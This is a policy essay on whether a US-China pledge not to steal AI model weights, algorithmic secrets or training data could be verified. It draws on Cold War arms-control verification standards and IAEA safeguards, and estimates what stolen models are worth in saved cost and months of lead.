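# Effective Verification and Pledges Not to Steal AI Technology

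## What a pledge not to steal AI covers and who can check it

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal, or knowingly support the theft of, another country's commercial AI technology. As in an arms control treaty, each side gives up something it could do in secret and wants to know whether the other keeps its word. During the Cold War, the United States came to judge arms treaties by "effective verification", the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. That standard developed around missiles and warheads, but an AI model is a computer file, which changes what a violation looks like, who can detect it and what can be done afterwards.

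Such a pledge would matter most between the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

### What there is to steal

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes the two stages that produce them. Pretraining builds the model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model performs specific tasks. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has enough chips to run them has the model without paying for either stage. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

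A developer also can't supervise how a thief uses stolen weights. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy running on someone else's machines. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note the same difficulty with models that anyone can download, since users can modify and run them without the developer's knowledge or control.

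Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how for training or running models, such as a way to keep a long training run stable or to get the same performance from half the chips. A thief who steals weights gets the current model, while algorithmic secrets help the thief build the next one. A method may fit on a page or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. A rival that later uses the method can say, sometimes truthfully, that its own staff thought of it.

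Training data is the material a model learns from. Much of it comes from the public internet and is hardly worth stealing. The valuable part is the data a developer has paid for or made itself, such as worked solutions written by specialists.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, needs no break-in. The copier opens accounts, sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model usually imitates the original's behaviour only partially. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would hit some Chinese laboratories soonest because the measures affect post-training for intermediate releases, while the large pretraining runs behind flagship models depend on computing power. If he is right, distillation gives the copier much less than stealing the weights would.

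### What the pledge would forbid

The pledge clearly bars a government's hackers from copying weights or code out of a company's network, and its intelligence officers from paying an employee to take them. It also covers knowing support, so the government may not hand either job to a contractor or a friendly company. Reading published research and downloading a model that its maker gives away remain lawful.

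Distillation is harder to classify. The copier has typically bought the model's answers, or at least obtained them through ordinary access, and is accused of using them without permission. Leaving distillation out of a pledge would omit the conduct that American officials have recently complained about most openly, but including it would make states answerable for what private customers do with a commercial service.

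What the pledge covers depends heavily on the words "knowingly support". Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably conducted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Awareness is a weaker charge than support, so a government that knows what its companies are doing and lets them continue might have kept a pledge in the ordinary wording, even if the whole American accusation is correct. Negotiators would have to decide whether the pledge obliges a state to stop thefts it learns about, which is a much larger promise than refraining from theft.

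The word "commercial" creates a similar gap. The same weights can be used to write advertising copy or to help plan a military operation, so if a pledge bans only theft for commercial advantage, a government can say it took the model for national defence. A pledge that protects commercial developers' property, whatever the thief's purpose, closes that gap, but it also requires intelligence services to forgo something they have strong reasons to want.

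The two countries would also gain unequally. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all of China's models are open source. Nobody needs to steal weights they can download, so a ban on stealing weights would mainly protect American companies. China would still have methods and data to protect, but it would give up more than it gained, at least on weights. The United States therefore has an extra reason to ask how it would know if China cheated.

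### From an alarm to an accusation

Suppose a developer's security staff notice that a server holding model weights has sent several hundred gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. They learned this through monitoring, which means gathering information about what a party does. The next step is attribution, which means establishing who carried out the intrusion and on whose behalf. Verification means judging from this information whether a state has complied with its pledge. Response is whatever the victim's government then does, from a private protest to sanctions.

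Attribution is rarely an issue in arms control. If a satellite photographs a banned missile at a country's own base, there is little doubt whose missile it is. When AI is stolen over a network, even perfect records kept by the developer may not show who took it. Intruders can route their traffic through computers in third countries, and a criminal gang, a company and an intelligence service can all use the same tools. Monitoring can therefore record the whole theft without establishing whether a country broke its pledge.

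The steps also compound, so a thief may be unlikely to face a response even if each step has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice half of all thefts and can confidently name the culprit in half of those cases, and that their government acts in half of the cases where it has a name. A thief then faces a response one time in eight.

### How a theft differs from a banned missile

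For a state considering a pledge not to steal AI, one advantage over a missile ban is that the victim can look for violations without anyone's permission. Theft takes place on the victim's own network, which it can search as thoroughly as it likes. A banned missile sits on the violator's territory, so the other side has to look for it by satellite or send inspectors, and inspectors need the violator's permission.

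A pledge not to steal AI is difficult to verify in a way that missile treaties were not, because the victim is normally a company that holds most of the evidence. Its government has to learn of the theft from the company or through its own intelligence work. The company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about the theft. The accused state faces a charge based on records that the accuser's side made and kept. A photograph of a missile can also be disputed, but inspectors can at least visit the site.

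After a theft, the developer still has its weights and the model runs as before, so nothing is missing that would prompt a search. If the intruder erased the traces, or if nobody was recording that server's traffic, the theft may leave no sign for anyone to find later.

The last difference is that a stolen model is harder to notice in use than a missile force. A missile force has to be tested, housed and maintained, which gives outsiders repeated chances to notice it. A stolen model can run in an ordinary data centre among thousands of legitimate jobs. Its holder can keep it for internal research and release only a later model developed partly with its help. Outsiders who missed the theft may therefore get no second chance to detect it. If they do detect it, they cannot undo it as they could by dismantling a missile, because deleting one copy does not show that no others exist.

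A state that has kept a pledge not to steal AI would find it hard to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. A no-theft pledge is an especially difficult negative claim to prove. To show that it holds no stolen model, a state would have to open all its computers to inspection, including those of its intelligence services, and even that would not rule out a stolen method that somebody had memorised.

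### What research on verifying AI agreements has covered

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns chips and training runs. A thorough example is the Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues, who define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. They separate unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, from cooperative ones, in which a "Prover" tries to show that it is complying and a "Verifier" examines the evidence. They then estimate how far states could verify five kinds of agreement: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how AI is developed and used.

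The paper's conclusions are fairly hopeful. States could already verify agreements to pool resources. They cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but five years of serious effort could make that possible, using special verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly checked facility for confidential computations. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

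None of the five families is a no-theft pledge, probably because the report focuses on chips. It does so because chips are physical objects, which makes it easier to place verifiable controls on them than on data and algorithms, the other two main inputs to AI. Thieves are after data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, as are weights. The closest the five families come to a no-theft pledge is agreements to share knowledge, where the sending state worries that the recipient will misuse or fail to safeguard what it receives. Unlike a victim of theft, however, the sending state chose to share the knowledge and knows exactly what it gave.

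The proposed verification methods could still help detect theft if inspectors used them at the thief's data centres. Inspectors who can check which models a data centre runs could, in principle, look for a match with a stolen one, but the obstacles are considerable. The victim would have to provide a way to recognise its weights without revealing them, the thief could alter the weights by further training, and comparing models would not reveal a stolen training method. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a scheme designed to catch large training runs could miss a small facility running a stolen copy. The thief's government would also have to agree to the inspections, so this approach loses the one advantage of monitoring the victim's own network, which doesn't need that agreement.

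### The US-China dialogue in 2026

Diplomacy so far has dealt mostly with other dangers. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Theft was therefore a concern from the start, but the concern was theft by third parties, which both governments would like to prevent.

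The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After that month's summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In their statements, neither government appears to say whether stealing a model would count as an incident. The channel might let one side ask the other about a suspected theft before accusing it publicly. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher interviewed by Lim and Kok, doubted whether the two sides would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also note that it does not involve the private sector. This is a serious omission for theft, because the companies hold the evidence.

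On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to be an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The account of his speech in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention theft. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the session 27 November. A news search up to 4 December found no report that the session took place, though it may have gone ahead quietly, and no report that theft was on the agenda.

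Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has suggested that the dialogue become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines on several matters, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal in their writing for Brookings, reply that it exceeds what one can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts to exchange information regularly without bargaining, and would leave red lines until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a restraint that each side wanted for its own reasons. By contrast, a country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to steal, and would probably want something in return for stopping. MacCarthy and Schonander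 are likely right about the next phase, but their approach offers no obvious route to a no-theft pledge later.

These accounts of the 2026 talks mention no pledge between states specifically against stealing AI, though one may exist elsewhere or in private. The closest thing to a mutual AI commitment from the autumn meetings concerns military decisions. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

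## How officials defined effective verification

American officials who wanted the Senate to approve a Cold War arms treaty had to explain how they would know if the Soviet Union cheated. Their testimony and speeches are the best evidence of what they meant by "effective verification". These statements are weaker evidence that the standard worked, because most of the officials were trying to win votes for a treaty and none could know what the Soviet Union had hidden.

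### Why detection alone does not deter

The strategist Fred Iklé (1960) wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* for the RAND Corporation before the United States and the Soviet Union had signed any treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gain. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further.

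Iklé took up the argument again in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) gives a detailed account of it. Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought people would forget violations too quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might lift them to protect policies it cared about more. He concluded that sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

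Even military measures might not deter cheating if they only restored the earlier balance. A cheater would gain if it went undetected and, if caught, would only return to where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country had to threaten to leave the violator worse off than before, by giving up negotiated restraint and spending more on arms. A potential violator had to believe that the injured country would accept the expense and the risk of a faster arms race.

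Roberts points out that Iklé had one agreement in mind almost throughout, a ban on nuclear tests. Restoration is fairly simple there, because the injured country can resume its own tests. It would be much harder under a no-theft pledge, because a country that leads in AI gains little by resuming its own theft from a country that is behind, and it cannot take back what the thief has learned. It would have to respond in some other way, such as with trade sanctions, one of the measures Iklé thought governments would find hard to keep up.

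### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced American-Soviet agreements in 1972 and 1979, which American officials defended as "adequately verifiable". In *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the physicist Allan Krass traces the phrase to President Nixon's instructions to the SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

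Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. The Agency listed four things to weigh: how friendly or hostile the parties were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. The amount of checking required therefore varied from treaty to treaty, and friendly states giving up a marginal weapon needed very little.

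Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, used this reasoning to defend the 1979 treaty. He told the Senate that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind" because any cheating small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily, and the United States would find out in time about any that did. The argument was plausible because both arsenals were already so large that a cheater needed many extra missiles to change the balance, and many missiles are hard to hide.

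Brown's argument depends on important violations being large, which is often untrue of AI. A state could commit a significant theft by copying a single file, without producing anything comparable to a field of missiles.

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Thomas Dewey (1987) explains in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the administration found the verification provisions of the 1979 SALT treaty and of a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests insufficient. By "effective" it meant, above all, more inspection on the ground. The SALT agreements counted missile launchers, which satellites could in theory see, rather than warheads, because counting warheads required inspections that Moscow refused.

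Dewey also rejected the older standard's assumptions that the mere possibility of detection deters cheating, that secret gains are too small to matter, and that a joint commission could settle complaints. He cited the new Soviet SS-25 missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar as violations that the United States had detected without getting a satisfactory result. He added that Washington's long argument over how to respond to them showed that detection does not guarantee a quick and firm response, which was the problem Iklé had identified in 1960.

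Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the change more constructively. He said negotiators would first decide which limits mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them, so they would no longer be limited to what could be monitored by satellite. They would also try to write rules that left fewer situations ambiguous.

Krass thought the new word was little more than a semantic and symbolic break with earlier administrations. He was right about the wording, since both standards require timely detection of significant cheating. But the method of verification did change two years after he wrote, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile sites.

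### Nitze's definition and its four tests

That agreement was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when negotiations opened in 1981, gave the best-known definition of effective verification at the Senate hearings on the treaty. He said verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quotes this definition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

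The definition contains four tests: significance, detection, timeliness and denial of the benefit. Verification has to pass all of them.

Nitze promised only that the United States would find militarily significant breaches. For a no-theft pledge, the equivalent is a theft large enough to change the strategic or competitive position of the thief or the victim. A spy who copied a company's staff directory would break the pledge, but a verification system that missed him could still be effective.

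For Nitze, detection meant finding the forbidden missiles, and he did not need a separate test for attribution. Under a no-theft pledge, detection has to include attribution, because the victim's government must know which state broke the pledge.

Whether a violation is detected in time depends on how long the response takes as well as how soon the violation becomes a threat. Suppose that hidden missiles would become a threat after a year and that the United States would need eight months to deploy forces to offset them. American inspectors would then have four months to find the missiles. If the response took more than a year, even immediate detection would be too late.

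Denying a thief the benefit of its theft is the hardest test for a no-theft pledge to meet. Trade sanctions may make a thief regret stealing a model, but they fail under Nitze's wording because the thief keeps the model and its benefit. By Iklé's reasoning, the same sanctions could deter the next theft if the thief lost more from them than it gained from stealing. A pledge could therefore discourage theft even if it fell short of effective verification.

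Nitze did not always include this last test. In a December 1987 speech, he said that the United States wanted to detect significant violations "in time to respond as necessary", without specifying that the response had to remove the benefit. He added that the ability to detect and respond would deter violations. This looser standard is probably closer to what a no-theft pledge could achieve.

### The argument about hidden missiles

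Nitze gave that speech to the National Press Club on 15 December, a week after the leaders signed the treaty. The text is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file that also contains press clippings from the ratification debate. He said American inspectors would count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction and check that none remained. They could return to the old sites at short notice. They would also monitor the factory that had assembled the SS-20, the three-warhead mobile missile that had caused the most alarm in Europe.

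Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could still hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only a right to inspect any place at any time, which the other side could not refuse, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil.

Nitze defended the treaty by arguing that a hidden missile would have little military value. A missile force needs test flights, trained troops and support bases, and he said the United States could detect all of these. The Soviet Union could either leave its hidden missiles untouched and lose confidence in them, or run them as a working force and expose them. Either way, it could not keep a militarily significant capability.

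This applied Brown's double bind to the use of weapons instead of their number. The inspectors did not have to find every missile, because the restrictions also made a hidden missile less valuable to the side hiding it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) makes the same distinction in a formal framework that includes verification's effect on both the value of cheating and the chance of detection.

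The argument mattered because American agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed. The Soviet Union declared about 650. According to a *New York City Tribune* article in the CIA file, the CIA and the State Department had expected 550 to 600 and then raised their estimate to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used that agency's data to argue that the Soviet Union might be concealing up to 300 missiles. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's defence secretary, replied that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles and that they would soon lose their military effectiveness.

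Nitze's reasoning conveniently allowed officials to support the treaty without settling the count. The *Tribune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had refused to lower his estimate under pressure from Carlucci. Nothing else in the file confirms this, but the dispute is a reason to treat official estimates with caution. Outsiders can more easily judge the argument about testing and training, since it does not depend on secret numbers.

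Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 January 1988 that the Soviet Union could maintain a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk", and with steadily falling reliability, according to Mary Belcher's *Washington Times* report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988). In December he had said that it could not maintain one at all. The later claim is easier to defend, but missiles that become unreliable over several years may still be dangerous in their first year.

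Permitted weapons could also provide cover for banned ones. Dewey noted that the SS-20's launchers closely resembled those of the SS-25, a longer-range missile, and that the Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. The INF Treaty did not ban the SS-25, so crews for hidden SS-20s might have practised on it, although they could not have tested the SS-20 itself this way.

A discovery in 1990 also gives some reason for doubt. East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile covered by the treaty. Hafemeister recounts that the United States learned only then that there were SS-23s in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had not declared the 72 missiles covered by its arrangements with East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements,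 partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's own Pershing missiles. The United States had evidently missed dozens of missiles of a banned type, though this does not refute Nitze's argument, which was about forces on Soviet territory.

The argument offers little reassurance about stolen AI, because a thief can secretly test and use a model in an ordinary data centre. A stolen model loses value as better models appear, but this happens whether or not anyone is watching.

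### Small violations and stricter treaties

James Baker, secretary of state under President George H. W. Bush, repeated Nitze's definition at the 1992 hearings on START I, the treaty that reduced the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons. As Hafemeister quotes him, Baker added that verification should enable the United States to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to its security.

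Baker's addition met some of the objections from people who thought every violation mattered. Krass calls them the "legalistic" school and contrasts them with a "substantive" school, which cared mainly about military consequences. The legalists argued that a party's behaviour in small matters showed whether it could be trusted in large ones. They also feared that a violator might use small breaches to test the other side's resolve, and that ignoring them would encourage larger ones. Under Baker's version the United States could still overlook a single marginal breach, but it had to notice a pattern of them. His wording did not specify how many breaches made a pattern or what the response should be.

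Patterns of small thefts would matter a great deal under a no-theft pledge. A state could take some training code from one company, a data set from another and a description of a failed experiment from a third. Each theft might be insignificant by itself, and each company would see only its own loss. Somebody would have to compare the companies' records to find the pattern, so companies would have to report even intrusions they considered trivial.

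Krass warned that enforcing small obligations requires closer and more comprehensive monitoring, which inevitably produces more false alarms and puts more strain on the analysts who sort through them. He also thought the legalists applied their own principle selectively. They compared treaties to contracts but often presumed that the Soviet Union would cheat, even though American law presumes that a party to a contract is innocent until someone proves a breach.

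Other critics accepted the INF Treaty but wanted stricter terms in the next one. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, warned against using its verification measures as a precedent for START, the proposed treaty on long-range weapons. Carlucci agreed that START would have to let American inspectors visit any Soviet missile site they suspected. Nitze had already given the technical reason in his December speech: the INF Treaty banned a class of missile, whereas START would set numerical limits. A single missile is enough to prove that a ban has been violated, but inspectors checking a limit need to know how many missiles there are in total.

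A no-theft pledge is like the INF Treaty in this respect. One confirmed copy of stolen weights on a government's computers would be strong evidence of a violation, and nobody would have to count any other copies. This advantage mostly disappears with algorithmic secrets, because a rival's use of the same method does not show that the rival stole it.

The most suspicious critics would have rejected any of these arrangements. Krass calls them the "metaphysical" school and quotes their favourite maxim: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. People who rely on it are asking for proof that no cheating has taken place, which no inspection system can provide. A senator of this school once asked Harold Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown replied that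 it would depend on the alternative. Krass takes the reply seriously because the alternative to agreeing on a workable standard of verification was no arms control.

Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming thought the debate over Soviet violations had become a quibble about technical and legal trivia, which distracted from the more basic question of how strong the American military was after two decades of arms control. A no-theft pledge could be a similar distraction if officials argued over individual breaches and neglected the security of the companies they were meant to protect.

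### Nuclear safeguards put numbers on the standard

Nitze and Baker gave no figures for what counted as significant or soon enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does have figures for nuclear material. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded.

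| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal weapon components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
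| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Each quantity is based on the amount of material needed to make one bomb. The quantities include material unavoidably lost in processing and manufacture, so they are not the same as a critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction. The figures for lower-grade uranium are larger because it needs further enrichment before use in a weapon. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so ten tonnes contain roughly 70 kilograms of that isotope, close to the 75 kilograms in the table.

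The last column gives conversion times, which the IAEA uses to work out how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. These choices make the estimates short and the resulting deadlines strict. Inspectors have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium, because a state could turn the metal into a weapon much sooner.

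The agency then sets an inspection goal with two parts. For quantity, inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more during an accounting period. For timeliness, they should be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity in a single action during the calendar year, which the agency calls "abrupt" diversion. The glossary also includes "protracted" diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. This deals with part of Baker's concern, since the agency can add up small losses.

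Detection probabilities are less uniform. When the agency plans its approach to a particular state, it can set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. In the glossary's one numerical example, inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects, such as a dummy fuel assembly in place of a real one. Physics and engineering help determine how much plutonium a bomb needs and how long it takes to shape the metal, but not how likely detection has to be. According to the glossary, deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable" but is expected to increase as detection improves.

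Krass found the same difficulty with nuclear tests. Scientists could calculate the probability that a network of seismographs would detect an explosion of a given size, but not how high that probability ought to be. A government that wanted assurance that it would detect a test might ask for 90 per cent, while one that considered what risk would deter a violator might accept 30 per cent. Krass concluded that there was no objective answer, because the choice depended on how hostile the parties were and what each would gain or lose.

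The threshold for significance also depends on what the violator already has. Krass describes a proposal for ending the production of nuclear weapons material, under which verification would be adequate if it could detect, with reasonable probability, secret output greater than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. About one tonne of plutonium a year could therefore go undetected, which is 125 times the eight kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Eight kilograms might give a state its first bomb, but a superpower with a huge arsenal would gain little from an extra tonne.

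Even so, the larger allowance would have been hard to defend in public. Krass calculated that one per cent of the American stockpile could supply at least 1,000 weapons. Brown predicted that a president who accepted an allowance like this would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

A threshold for stolen AI would have to take account of the thief's position in the same way. The weights of a leading model would greatly help a country with nothing comparable, but might add little for a country whose own models were almost as good. Even with an agreed threshold, the nuclear accounting method would not work for AI. Inspectors can find missing plutonium by comparing the amount in a store with the amount in its records, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a file.

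### Political choices behind the standard

In the SIPRI chapter, Krass argues that phrases such as "significant military risk" conceal a disagreement about strategy. Some Americans believed that nuclear weapons served mainly to deter their use by others. In their view, a few hidden missiles did not matter much, because the United States could tolerate fairly large changes in the balance as long as it could retaliate after an attack. Others believed that even a marginal advantage brought political influence, so they wanted verification that would catch small violations. The two groups could agree on what satellites and inspectors would see and still disagree about whether a treaty was verifiable.

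Krass also suspected that some officials used verification as a respectable reason for opposing treaties they did not want. He cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The analysis concluded that many of the officials involved opposed the idea of a ban.

Officials showed a similar flexibility in the other direction during the INF negotiations. Dewey records that on 24 August 1987 the administration withdrew its demand for continuous monitoring of specified sites for making, assembling, repairing and storing missiles. The treaty it signed in December provided for monitoring at a plant that had assembled SS-20s, but not for inspection of any site on demand, which the United States did not want to grant in return. Nitze called the resulting system effective, and his argument about hidden missiles gave him a reason to do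 so, but what both sides would accept had already shaped the system.

Krass nevertheless preferred a standard based on military significance to the alternatives. He thought it was less vulnerable to ambiguity and false alarms, and would at least focus the argument on the strategic questions people really disagreed about. A no-theft pledge would raise such a question too. People who think a few months' lead in AI can bring lasting power will see the theft of one model's weights as a disaster and demand very strict verification, while those who expect competitors to catch up anyway will see less to lose and may accept much weaker checks.

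## Estimates of what stolen AI technology is worth

AI has no agreed figure for a significant theft, whereas nuclear inspectors can start from eight kilograms of plutonium. A government that wanted such a figure would first have to decide what to measure. It could measure the development cost the thief saves, the months of lead it gains, the dangerous capability it acquires, or the computing power it needs to make any use of what it took.

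The estimates for model weights all concern thefts that may never have happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. By contrast, Macias (2026), in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, reported an alleged theft of know-how, based on a former CIA officer's account of an engineer who took AI secrets from Google and built a company on them.

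### Development cost saved

The simplest estimate is what the victim spent to develop the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives a similar figure for the computing, data and engineering that go into training.

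Deciding which costs belong in the total is hard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites two figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million, about ninety times as much. Since the same hardware serves many models, the right figure for V3 lies somewhere between the two.

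The victim's spending is also a poor guide to the thief's savings, because the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the decline at about fourfold a year for a model at the level of GPT-4, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, the saving halves every six months, so a model that cost $400 million would cost $100 million to match after one year and $25 million after two.

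The value of stolen model weights can disappear sooner if a comparable model becomes free to download. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By late April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 151 on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and GPT-5 scored 150. A thief who took GPT-5's weights in May 2026 would have saved almost nothing, however much OpenAI had spent making them.

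A resale price might be a better measure, but nobody has observed one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that other states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model. He doubts this guess, partly because free models are so close behind, and says he wrote the post hastily.

### Months of lead gained

Lead is easier to estimate, because Epoch AI scores most important models on the same index. Epoch found that the best open models (those with downloadable weights) lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer whose model is as good as the best open ones would gain a little under five points by stealing the best released model. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months apart.

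Five points is probably too low. Epoch AI also measured the gap in scores directly over the same months and found an average of eight points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled test results, and it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those re-estimates. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the lag would be six months, or seven points at the usual rate. The frontier was also rising unusually fast, from 155 in December 2025 to almost 162 in late April. The direct gap is the better figure for a theft, because the thief immediately gets the best model of the day.

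The gain also depends on who steals and when. In early July 2026 the highest-scoring released model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The Chinese company Z.ai would have gained about ten points by stealing it, because its open model GLM-5.2 scored 152. Moonshot, also Chinese, would have gained only about five, because Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July, scored 157.3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts Kimi K3 among the open models capable of many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

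Other measurements also show open models behind closed ones, though by different amounts. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on an index from another firm, Artificial Analysis, but scored nine points below Claude Fable 5. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a measured lag of four months is closer to eight. Epoch also suspects that the gap is understated, and thinks developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the public tests.

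For a state, the relevant comparison is with its own country's best models, open or closed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points.

None of these leads would last long, because the thief's own models would keep improving. If they improved at the same rate as everyone else's, a developer five points behind would reach the stolen model's level on its own in about four months. Its gain from the theft would shrink from five points to zero over that time, though it would keep whatever it had accomplished with the stolen model.

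That calculation assumes a laggard can keep pace, which may be wrong. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. Epoch measures the backward-looking gap, but the time a thief saves is the forward-looking gap, which could be much longer for a developer short of chips or staff.

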